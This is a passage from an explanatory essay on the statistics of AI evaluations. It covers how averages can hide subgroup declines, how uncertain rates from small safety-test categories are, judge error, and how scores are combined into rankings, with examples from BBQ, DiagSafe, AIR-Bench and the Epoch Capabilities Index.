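An average can also hide a change for the worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to be less biased about gender, then checked whether their bias about other things, such as age, religion and physical appearance, had changed. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a bad preschool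 teacher. Half the questions are ambiguous like this one, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include enough information to answer, for example that the female teacher had many bad reviews.

The researchers trained each model on about 3,800 gender questions, using pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Overall accuracy then rose for every kind of bias in all three models. The average gain was 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A reader who saw only these totals would conclude that training on gender had helped everywhere.

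The results for physical appearance look very different when the ambiguous and clear questions are separated. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Physical appearance | All questions | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 | +25.1 | −11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | +20.3 | −14.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | +8.8 | −2.4 |

All three models got better at using evidence about people's appearance, but became more likely to pick somebody when they had no such evidence. Llama also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0 points).

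Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but it is a simpler problem. The two kinds of question have almost equal weight before and after training, so the mix barely changes. One effect is positive and the other negative, and the average takes the sign of the larger. Giving both models the same mix of prompts resolves Simpson's paradox, but no choice of mix would reveal two opposite effects, which appear only when each kind of question has its own figure.

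The declines for Mistral and Llama are large enough to take seriously. After the training, Llama answered about 113 fewer of the 788 ambiguous appearance questions correctly. Mistral answered about 60 fewer correctly, even though it gave more answers in a valid format than before. The evidence for Qwen is weaker, since its decline amounts to 19 questions. The researchers report that this decline is statistically significant, but one of their p-values for Qwen's ambiguous questions is 1.611. A p-value cannot exceed 1, so those calculations need checking.

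The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark, and accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed a stereotype or went against it. The study is good evidence that the total hid a decline in accuracy, but weaker evidence that the models would treat people less fairly in real use.

### From category averages to single items

A pattern across categories may not hold for the individual items within them. For instance, if the categories with the most role-play prompts also had the highest unsafe rates, a reader without item results might conclude that role-play makes a model less safe. This inference would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds for the individual members of the groups. "Ecological" here means that the analysis is of groups.

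The classic example comes from a 1950 article by the sociologist William S. Robinson. As Charpentier recounts, Robinson found that American states with more immigrants tended to have higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less literate on average than other people. Both findings can be true if, for example, immigrants tended to settle in states where most other residents could read.

Here is how it could happen in a safety test with two invented categories of 100 prompts each.

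| | Role-play prompts | Plain prompts | Whole category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category X | 12 unsafe of 60 (20%) | 16 unsafe of 40 (40%) | 28% |
| Category Y | 2 unsafe of 40 (5%) | 12 unsafe of 60 (20%) | 14% |
| Both | 14 unsafe of 100 (14%) | 28 unsafe of 100 (28%) | 21% |

Category X has more role-play prompts than category Y and twice the unsafe rate. But in both categories, and in the two combined, role-play prompts drew unsafe answers at most half as often as plain prompts. Category X has a high rate because the model handles its subject badly. A developer who saw only the category rates might spend months training the model to resist role-play instead of improving how it handles that subject.

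More categories would not necessarily help. Even with 50 instead of two, the correlation across categories between role-play and unsafe answers could be strong and statistically significant but have the wrong sign for individual prompts. The item results would show the correct sign if each item were labeled for role-play.

### When a total is a good guide

A total is informative about its parts when there is good reason to think that the parts are similar. The earlier formula can be rearranged to show how similar they need to be:

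r − m = (1 − w) × (r − s)

A category's rate is closer to the overall rate than to the rate for the rest of the test. If a reader knows that no category differs from the rest of the test by more than 3 percentage points, then the overall rate is within 3 points of every category's rate. But this is hard to know without seeing the category results. In the example report, the rate for fraud is 47 points above the rate for the rest of the test, and a reader couldn't tell that from the overall rate of 2%.

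Results from other models on the same test are the most obvious source of such knowledge. For MiniMax-M3 on DiagSafe, a reader who guessed that each of the 11 categories had the overall rate of 18.9% would be wrong by 3.6 points on average and 8.4 at most. That overall rate is mathematically compatible with any rate from 0% to 100% in a category with one-eleventh of the prompts, so the total is much more informative in practice than those limits suggest. The same guess for the 34 subcategories would be wrong by 5.4 points on average, with larger errors at the extremes, where the actual rates were 5.7% for child sexual content and 37.6% for copyright.

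Earlier results can also show whether a category's rate tends to be above or below the total. All 11 models in the main DiagSafe experiment had a lower unsafe rate on child safety than on the whole test, so someone who knew only a new model's total could reasonably expect its child safety rate to be lower. Ten of the 11 had a higher unsafe rate on intellectual property than overall, but GPT-OSS-120B had a lower one (8.6% against 12.1%), so this kind of pattern can fail for a particular model.

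A large difference between two models' overall scores is a fairly safe guide to which one does better in individual subcategories. Qwen3.6-27B had an overall unsafe rate of 7.8%, compared with 42.2% for Llama-3.3-70B, and its rate was lower in all 34 subcategories. When the gap is only two points, as between Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the overall score is a poor guide to which model does better in any given subcategory.

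Past results are least reliable when a developer has just trained a model to fix one problem. Such training is meant to change one category relative to the others, and the gender experiment showed that it can also change the others' scores by different amounts and in different directions. The acceptable error also depends on the risk. A five-point error on copyright may not matter much to most buyers, but an evaluator worried about nuclear weapons would want to measure that subcategory directly.

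## How few items a narrow category contains, and what follows

A rate measured directly for a subcategory uses only that subcategory's prompts, which may be very few. The example report has 1,200 prompts, but only 25 are about fraud. Finer results show more precisely where a model fails, but each rate is less certain.

### What a clean result rules out

The chatbot in the example report gave no unsafe answers to the 25 theft prompts. Its true unsafe rate for theft could still be well above zero. Suppose it would fail a share r of all theft prompts like these. If the prompts are independent, the chance that it answers n of them safely is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

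upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a chatbot passes all 25 theft prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 11.3%. A chatbot that fails one theft prompt in nine would still pass all 25 about one time in twenty. For larger groups, 3/n gives almost the same limit, where n is the number of prompts.

| Prompts, all answered safely | A group of this size | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
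| 1,200 | The example report, whole test | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | One AILuminate category | 0.3% |
| 100 | The example report, one category | 3.0% |
| 25 | The example report, one subcategory | 11.3% |
| 18 | AIR-Bench, average narrow category | 15% |
| 10 | One SORRY-Bench category | 26% |

AIR-Bench divides its 5,694 prompts among 314 narrow categories, an average of about 18 each. A model could refuse every prompt in a category and still fail on one in seven similar requests.

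Rates above zero are uncertain too. A standard exact method gives 95% ranges of 1.3% to 3.0% for the whole example test, 6% to 20% for nonviolent crime and 28% to 69% for fraud. The fraud rate is the least precise of the three, but even the bottom of its range is far above the rates elsewhere in the test, so a developer has good reason to act on it.

Many reports give no ranges. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that they were rare and urged evaluators to publish a standard error beside every score. For a rate p from n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% range is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The range relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

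The method is unreliable in small categories. With no unsafe answers, p and the standard error are both 0, so the range runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It also found that bootstrapping, which recalculates the rate on random resamples of the results, performs poorly. In the theft subcategory, for example, every resample of the 25 safe answers would contain only safe answers. The paper recommends exact or Bayesian ranges instead.

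Repeating the same 25 prompts only partly makes up for having so few. Models often answer a prompt differently each time, and repeats average out that variation, but they add no new prompts. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance (the standard error squared) by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats could never cut it by more than two thirds, so in that case 25 questions repeated endlessly would give the same variance as 75 asked once.

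*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to those in the set. Repeating the same questions can estimate benchmark accuracy precisely, but not generalized accuracy. A reader who wants to know about fraud in general needs generalized accuracy, and estimating it assumes that the evaluator's prompts are a fair sample of fraud requests.

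NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that publication, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One has word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently than each logic problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain more from adding new questions to the table task, and more from repeating questions on the logic task.

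### Prompts made from other prompts

Test writers often make several prompts from one, so the prompts are not independent. For AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues wrote 5 to 10 base prompts per narrow category and rewrote each one twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority, such as a claim that experts endorse the request. A category of 18 prompts therefore contains about six different requests. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so the second and third versions add less information than new requests would.

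A standard formula estimates how many independent prompts the set is worth. If the groups have g prompts each and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number = n / (1 + (g − 1) × ρ)

If 18 prompts come in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group, the effective number of prompts is 18/2, or 9. The upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect result then rises from 15% to about 28%.

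The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. With no correlation the limit would stay at 15%, and with perfect correlation the 18 prompts would count as only six independent prompts, for a limit of 39%. An evaluator could estimate the correlation from the item results, but not in a category where every answer was safe, because the results don't vary. The estimate would have to come from other categories, or from other models that failed some of the same prompts.

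Miller measured the effect of grouping questions on three capability tests. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for the grouping. Information falls with the square of that ratio, so the questions gave about as much information as a ninth as many independent ones would. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has the same maths questions in many languages, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. Because the effect varies this much, evaluators have to check it for each test.

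*evalci* (2026) notes that the methods for doing this are decades old. It presents a software library for these calculations, arguing that evaluators lacked a standard tool rather than a theory.

### Many categories, many false alarms

A report with 48 subcategory rates gives readers 48 chances to find something alarming. When nothing is wrong, a statistical test at the 5% level still raises a false alarm 5% of the time. 48 such tests would produce 2.4 false alarms on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be over 90%.

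In the example report, 12 unsafe answers fall outside nonviolent crime. If they landed at random among the other 44 subcategories, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one subcategory got two or more. That subcategory would have a rate of at least 8%, four times the overall rate, purely by chance. A developer could then spend weeks trying to fix a problem that didn't exist.

The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 48 subcategories, a result counts only if chance would produce it at most about 0.1% of the time. The fraud result passes easily. If the chatbot's true rate of unsafe answers on fraud were 2%, the chance of 12 or more in 25 would be less than one in a trillion.

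But the correction makes real problems easier to miss. If the normal rate is 1%, a subcategory of 25 prompts needs at least four unsafe answers to be flagged under the stricter test. A subcategory with a true rate of 8% would produce that many only about one time in seven.

In DiagSafe, the gap on radiological and nuclear prompts between MiniMax-M3 (26.0%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (11.6%) is the widest among the three models that Li and colleagues compared. They give no prompt counts for the subcategories, but nine of the 11 models have rates in this one that are whole multiples of 2%, as they would with 50 prompts. MiniMax's 26.0% is therefore probably 13 of 50. DeepSeek's 11.6% fits 5 of 43, which suggests that seven of its answers are missing from the calculation.

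With those counts, Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.11. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap at least this unlikely would appear about 11% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant even at the usual 5% level.

Both models received the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could be more sensitive. Miller recommends this kind of paired analysis because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and the shared difficulty cancels out. The analysis requires the item results, but the best possible case can be calculated without them. Suppose MiniMax failed all five prompts that DeepSeek failed, plus eight that DeepSeek answered safely. The p-value would then be 0.008, which is above the threshold of 0.0015 after correcting for 34 subcategories. Correcting for the three possible pairs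 of models in each subcategory as well would lower the threshold further.

So the widest gap in the comparison could well be due to chance. Seven answers are also missing, and if all of them were unsafe, DeepSeek's rate would be 24%, almost the same as MiniMax's.

A difference between models across a whole category is better supported. For weapons of mass destruction and explosives, the published rates correspond to about 15 unsafe answers from Gemma-4-31B and 44 from MiniMax-M3, out of about 234 prompts each. The p-value is about 0.0001, well below the threshold of 0.0045 after correcting for 11 categories. It would be borderline if this pair had been picked as the most striking contrast among all 55 pairs of models. These calculations also treat the prompts as independent, but many of DiagSafe's hidden requests are rewrites of direct requests in the same test, so the true p-values are probably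 somewhat higher.

### Borrowing strength from other categories

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each small category's rate from its own data alone and giving every category the overall rate. The less data a category has, the more its estimate moves towards the overall rate.

Suppose the evaluator in the example report treats what is known about the other subcategories as equivalent to 50 extra prompts with an unsafe rate of 2%, or one unsafe answer. This starting assumption is called a prior. For k unsafe answers in n prompts, the estimate is

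(k + 1) / (n + 50)

The rate for theft rises from 0% (0 of 25) to 1.3% (1 of 75), which is more believable than exactly zero, and its 95% upper limit falls from 11.3% to 4.0%. The rate for fraud falls from 48% (12 of 25) to 17% (13 of 75).

The estimate for theft is an improvement if theft is like most other subcategories. The estimate for fraud is probably much worse than the raw rate, because a method meant to smooth out flukes has also removed most of a real concentration of failures. The estimate's 95% range would run from roughly 10% to 27%, which excludes the 48% that the evaluator observed.

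These estimates depend on the strength of the prior, and the choice of 50 prompts was arbitrary. A hierarchical model estimates the strength from how much the categories vary. In the example report, the fraud result makes the subcategories look as if they vary widely, which would suggest a prior worth only about five prompts. The estimate for fraud would then be 40%. But the same weak prior would apply to the other 47 subcategories, so a single unsafe answer in 25 would give 3.7%, close to the raw 4%. One extreme category can therefore remove most of the prior's benefit for the rest, unless the evaluator uses a model that allows for a few outliers.

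*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents hierarchical models and software for AI evaluations. The models can place items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, and the paper recommends them especially for tests with fewer than 20 data points. It also argues that they need no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything at once.

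Pooling is reasonable because it shrinks the extreme results that cause most false alarms. In DiagSafe, a prior worth 50 prompts at each model's overall rate would cut the gap on nuclear prompts from 14 points to about 6. But this protection is only as good as the statistical model's assumptions about how categories vary.

In one worked example, Luettgau and colleagues estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items, close to the plain averages. Their prior assumed that domains differ only slightly, by about 0.1 on the model's log-odds scale. Near a rate of 2%, that is the difference between 2% and 2.2%. With thousands of items, the data easily outweighed the prior, but an evaluator who used the same prior for subcategories of 25 prompts could severely shrink the estimate for a real cluster. Luettgau and colleagues do recommend checking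 what a prior implies before using it.

One of their rules is risky for small categories. If one model's range lies wholly inside another's, they conclude that the two perform equally well. But a range can be wide because there is little data. For example, the range for 12 unsafe answers in 25 would contain the whole range for 350 in 1,000, even though the first model's true rate could be 60% and the second's is close to 35%. The sensible conclusion is that 25 answers are too few to show whether the models differ.

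Keller and colleagues tested a related family of statistical models on results from 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. Their hierarchical models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower ranges. They require more assumptions about the data but offer some ways to check those assumptions. *New Report* shows the ranges narrowing for GPQA-Diamond, a test of science questions, where the aim was to score the whole benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence about small safety categories in which failures are rare.

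Other researchers use the same ideas. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) combines a prior with observed counts, as in the theft calculation, and extends the method to answers with more than two possible grades. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to check whether ending a test early changes its conclusions. The model pools several comparisons so that the clear ones help settle the undecided ones.

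Pooling can hide what a narrow category is meant to show, so an evaluator who publishes pooled estimates should print the raw counts beside them. If a report gives the fraud result as "17% (12 of 25)", a reader can see that the raw rate, 48%, is far above the pooled estimate and knows to ask about fraud.

### When the judge errs more in some categories

The ranges so far assume that every mark is correct, but an automatic judge makes mistakes. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe answer and wrongly marks 2% of safe ones as unsafe. Given 1,200 answers from a perfectly safe chatbot, it would report about 24 as unsafe, the same total as in the example report.

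If the judge erred at a steady 2% rate, its errors would be scattered across the test, and 12 would almost never fall in fraud. But a judge that misclassified warnings about scams as instructions for running them could produce that cluster. Adding prompts wouldn't fix this, because the judge would make the same error on the new ones, and the range would narrow around the wrong rate.

If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs in a category, the rate can be corrected. Let s be the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as unsafe. Then

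true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

The reported rate for fraud is 48%. If the judge has s = 90% and f = 10%, the true rate is 47.5%, so the correction hardly matters. If f were 40%, the true rate would be 16%.

There is some evidence that errors vary this much. Li and colleagues cite work by Xiaodong Liu and others in which agreement between judges fell to 22% in certain categories, and changing the judge shifted the attack success rate by nearly 30 points. In Li and colleagues' own check against human labels, one specialised classifier agreed with people on 69% of answers, compared with 95% for Hy3.

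That check used 236 answers, or about seven for each of DiagSafe's 34 subcategories. Even if the judge were right on all seven answers in a subcategory, its error rate there could still be as high as 35%, by the same formula that gives the limits for unsafe answers. The high overall agreement is therefore good evidence for the whole test but little evidence about any one subcategory. AIR-Bench has a similar problem because it uses 314 separate sets of judging instructions, and each set can have its own faults.

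Any correction is also uncertain, because the evaluator has to estimate s and f from a limited number of human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package designed for small tests with automatic judges. The package uses conventional rather than Bayesian statistics, although the paper describes Bayesian methods as more principled for small samples. The paper also raises the question of whether users would consider well-calculated uncertainty when making decisions, but does not test it.

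### How many items are enough

The number of prompts needed depends on what the evaluator wants to show. The figures below assume independent prompts and a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Show that a rate is below 10%, with no unsafe answers | 29 |
| Show that it is below 5%, with no unsafe answers | 59 |
| Show that it is below 1%, with no unsafe answers | 299 |
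| Show that it is below 0.1%, with no unsafe answers | 2,995 |
| Estimate a rate near 10% to within 5 points | about 140 |
| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 points | about 385 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a model gives unsafe answers less than 1% of the time takes 299 prompts if no answer is unsafe, and 473 if one is. If the prompts come in groups of three, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5, both numbers double.

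If two models' true rates on nuclear prompts were 26.0% and 11.6%, an evaluator would need about 110 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Correcting for 34 subcategories raises the number to about 230, while DiagSafe seems to have 50. Pairing the results could reduce the number needed. Miller recommends calculating this number, which is called a power analysis, before running a test, to avoid comparisons that are unlikely to give an answer.

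Showing that all 48 subcategories in the example report are below 1% would take at least 14,352 prompts, and doing it for AIR-Bench's 314 categories would take almost 94,000. Generating that many is feasible, but making them truly different and checking the judge in every category would be much harder.

An evaluator doesn't have to test every subcategory equally. *Don't Pass@k* proposes adding samples until each range reaches a width set in advance, so that more samples go to the results that are still unclear. A bank's evaluator might write 300 prompts on fraud and only 25 on animal welfare, then reweight the categories when calculating the overall rate.

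## How scores are combined into one number or ranking

An evaluator who writes 300 prompts on fraud and 25 on animal welfare has to decide how much each subject should count towards the overall score. Every overall score depends on a rule of this kind, and a different rule applied to the same answers can double the score or change which of two models ranks first. The rule also determines what a reader can infer from the overall score about the scores for individual subjects.

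### Averages

A pooled average counts every item equally, and a category average counts every category equally. In the example report both are 2%, and they match because each of the 12 categories has 100 prompts. The table shows how two changes would affect these averages and the failure rate in the worst category. In the first, the evaluator writes 75 more fraud prompts and the chatbot fails 48% of them, the same rate as on the existing fraud prompts. In the second, the evaluator keeps the original 1,200 answers but makes fraud a separate 13th category.

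| | Original report | 75 more fraud prompts | Fraud as a separate category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 2.0% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Category average | 2.0% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Worst category | 12% | 27% | 48% |

The pooled average depends on how many prompts the evaluator wrote on each subject. Redrawing the category boundaries doesn't change it, but can change the category average a lot. Once fraud is a separate category, it has the same weight as privacy or hate speech, and the total more than doubles even though the answers are the same.

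The extra fraud prompts also raise the category average, because fraud then makes up 100 of the 175 nonviolent crime prompts. An evaluator can prevent this by averaging first across the subcategories in each category and then across the categories. Nonviolent crime would stay at 12% and the total at 2%, however many fraud prompts there were.

A reader can calculate the number of unsafe answers from the pooled average and the number of prompts, but not from a category average if the categories differ in size. A category average also gives each answer in a small category more influence. If one of 12 categories has 10 prompts, one unsafe answer there raises the category average by 0.8 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 points in a category of 100.

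In a weighted average, the evaluator chooses the weights directly:

total = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₖ × rₖ

Here r₁ to rₖ are the category rates, and the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1. Suppose a bank expects half of the harmful requests it receives to be about fraud. If it gives fraud a weight of one half and all the other prompts together the other half, the total is 24.5%. A company that already blocks every request about nonviolent crime might give that category a weight of zero, which makes the total 1.1%. Each total is reasonable for the company that calculated it but would not help the other. If a report includes the category rates, readers can apply their own weights.

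In all these averages, good results can make up for bad ones. If the developer in the example report eliminated the twelve scattered unsafe answers, the overall rate of unsafe answers would fall by half, to 1%, but the chatbot would still fail 48% of the fraud prompts.

### The worst category

To keep good results from hiding bad ones, an evaluator can report only the highest category rate. In the example report that rate is 12%, so readers know that no category is above 12%. From the overall average, they could conclude only that no category was above 24%. A subcategory can still be above 12%, as fraud is.

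Scoring a chatbot by its worst category doesn't show how many categories are bad. A chatbot with a 12% rate in one category and lower rates in the others gets the same score as one with 12% in all of them. The score also doesn't reflect improvements outside the worst category.

When a test has many small categories, some will have high failure rates by chance, so a test with finer categories will tend to report a worse result for the same model's worst category. Repeating the test with new prompts will usually show that category improving, even if the model hasn't changed.

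### The highest severity

The rates so far count unsafe answers but don't measure how bad they are. Some tests grade severity instead, so they need a way to combine the grades. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) tested six small language models, three general and three with extra medical training, on 200 questions from real patients.

Three other language models graded the severity of six kinds of risky language in the answers from 0 to 5, including instructions to change treatment, specific doses and overconfident claims. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1. The overall risk of an answer is its highest grade. A separate figure, the breadth, is the number of kinds present.

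Doshi uses the highest grade because the grades are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. With ordinal grades, which model has the worse average can depend on how the grades are numbered. Suppose one model gives two answers graded 0 and 5, and another gives two answers graded 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second model looks worse. If the six grades were instead numbered 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the averages would be 8 and 4, and the first model would look worse. The first model has the highest grade under either numbering.

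The breadth is useful because the highest grade doesn't show how many problems an answer has. An answer with one serious problem and an answer with four have the same highest grade but different breadths. Neither figure shows how severe the lesser problems are. Taking the maximum works better for one answer than for a whole test, because a single catastrophic answer would give a model the most severe grade, and a longer test is more likely to produce one.

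The study then averages the grades across judges and answers. The six models' averages lie between 1.24 and 1.43, and Doshi concludes that medical training changed the kind of risk without reducing the amount. The averages are weak evidence about the amount, because assigning different numbers to the grades might have separated the models. Reporting the share of answers at each grade would have avoided this problem.

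The evidence that the kind of risk changed is stronger. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, had almost the same average as the original (1.41 against 1.43). It was more often or more severely overconfident, but its language about dangerous medicines and when to seek urgent care was less risky. However, the judges agreed least on overconfidence and dangerous medicines, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of only 0.19 for one and 0.31 for the other.

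### Average rank and win rate

Different tests often use different scales, such as a percentage, a grade from 0 to 5 or a time in seconds. One way to combine them is to use only the order of the models on each test. An average rank is the mean of a model's positions. A win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models, across all the tests, that a model wins. If there are no ties, the two give the same order, because for m models

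win rate = (m − average rank) / (m − 1)

These rules preserve which model did better on each test, and no test can dominate just because its scores are more spread out. But they discard the size of each difference. A model that had slightly lower unsafe rates than its rival in 11 categories, and a rate 40 percentage points higher for nuclear weapons, would win 11 of the 12 comparisons.

They can also make the order of two models depend on a third. Suppose three models, A, B and C, take five tests. On three tests the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A.

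| | Win rate with C included | Win rate without C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | – |

Without C, A ranks first because it beats B on three of the five tests. When C is included, B ranks first because it beats C on all five tests, while A beats C on only three. The scores of A and B are the same in both rankings. A buyer choosing between A and B could therefore get either answer, depending on whether the leaderboard lists C, even if the buyer would never consider C.

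### Arrow's theorem

No other rule based only on ranks can fully avoid such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for voting in 1950, and Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, adapted the theorem by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. If there are at least three tests and at least three models, no rule that uses only the order of the models on each test can meet all four of these conditions:

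- It produces a ranking for every possible combination of results.
- If one model beats another on every test, it also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each test, and not on any other model.
- No single test always decides the overall order.

The win rate fails the third condition. An average of scores isn't subject to the theorem, because it uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, and removing C would not change the averages of A and B. But averaging makes sense only if a ten-point gap means the same on every test. If the models' scores are far apart on one test and close together on the others, that test will largely decide the ranking.

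Zhang and Hardt measured how much this matters on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They calculated each benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if every test puts the models in the same order and 1 if the orders have nothing in common. They then looked for changes that should be irrelevant but would alter the overall ranking as much as possible.

For the benchmarks that average scores, the change replaced some of the correct answers in a test's answer key with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test but should not change their order. The more diverse benchmarks were much more sensitive to the change, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of model pairs that swapped places. On OpenLLM, a diverse leaderboard, 54% of pairs swapped, compared with 12% on the less diverse SuperGLUE. One of OpenLLM's 100 models moved about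 85 places.

These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most damaging combination of changes and could randomise almost the whole answer key of some tests, which is close to leaving those tests out. When they had to leave at least half of every answer key unchanged, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs of models still swapped order, and one model moved about 45 places.

For the win-rate benchmarks, they took the top 20% of the models and added the weaker models that most changed the order of those top models. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved at least half of the possible distance. Most of these benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top 20% is about five models and half of the possible distance is only two places. The correlation with diversity was also lower, at 0.61.

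The results are a reason for caution about overall rankings in safety tests, which usually cover very different categories by design. If models rank differently across categories, the overall ranking depends heavily on the rule and weights the evaluator uses to combine the scores.

### When a consistent ranking is possible

Arrow's theorem assumes a rule must work for every possible combination of results, including ones that may never occur. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *Beyond Arrow* and ask which patterns in the results allow a consistent ranking.

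Pairwise majority ranks one model above another if it wins on more of the measures. Adding a model can't reverse the order of two others, because that order depends only on their own scores. But the rankings can form a cycle. On the Formal Logic questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and answer length. Each model loses to one of the others, so none can come first.

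Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. They had searched for sets of three measures that would produce one, so cycles may not be common among all possible sets. Average rank can't produce cycles, but under it, adding a model changed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In one case, including Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth.

The paper's main condition for avoiding cycles is single-peakedness. It holds if the models can be put in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if the line runs from the smallest model to the largest, speed might peak at the small end, accuracy at the large end, and value for money somewhere in the middle. The paper also proves that pairwise majority works under two other conditions, one about whether the measures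 divide the models into the same groups and one about how far apart the measures' rankings are.

In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures (41%), the results were single-peaked in all 57 subjects, so a consistent ranking was often possible. However, this condition is easier to meet with fewer models. The figure also may not apply to safety categories, because the study used measures such as accuracy and speed.

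The five tests of A, B and C meet the condition when the models are lined up in alphabetical order. Pairwise majority ranks A first, B second and C third, and A stays ahead of B if C is removed. This ranking doesn't show that A comes last on two of the five tests, while B never does. A buyer who mainly wanted to avoid bad surprises might still prefer B.

### One ability behind many tests

Averages and ranks both become awkward when models have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating a single ability for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each test b has a difficulty D and a slope α, each model m has one ability C, and the expected score is

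score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope shows how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is steeper when a test's questions are all about equally hard. A model with an ability of 2 has an expected score of 73% on a test with a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2, and 12% on a test with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope.

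The method connects tests through the models they share. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test puts both models and all three tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

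Unlike an average, the index can be converted back into an expected score on each test, including tests the model hasn't taken. The expected scores explained an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores for tests with more than 40 scores, and 71% for tests with more than 25. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers fitted the curves to the same scores. A stricter check would be to leave some scores out of the fitting and then predict them.

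The ability estimates also track a different measure, the time horizon estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The ability estimates explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the single tests with enough data.

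The estimate of a model's score on a test it hasn't taken is most trustworthy when many other models have taken the test and some of them did well. The test also has to draw on much the same skills as the others in the index. On the newest and hardest tests, nearly every score is close to zero, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates how difficult these tests are.

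A single ability estimate doesn't fully describe models whose developers have specialised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its estimated ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies concentrated on different skills. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index value even if it is very capable in its field.

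Nor is there reason to expect the index, which combines tests of capability, to predict a propensity such as an unsafe rate.

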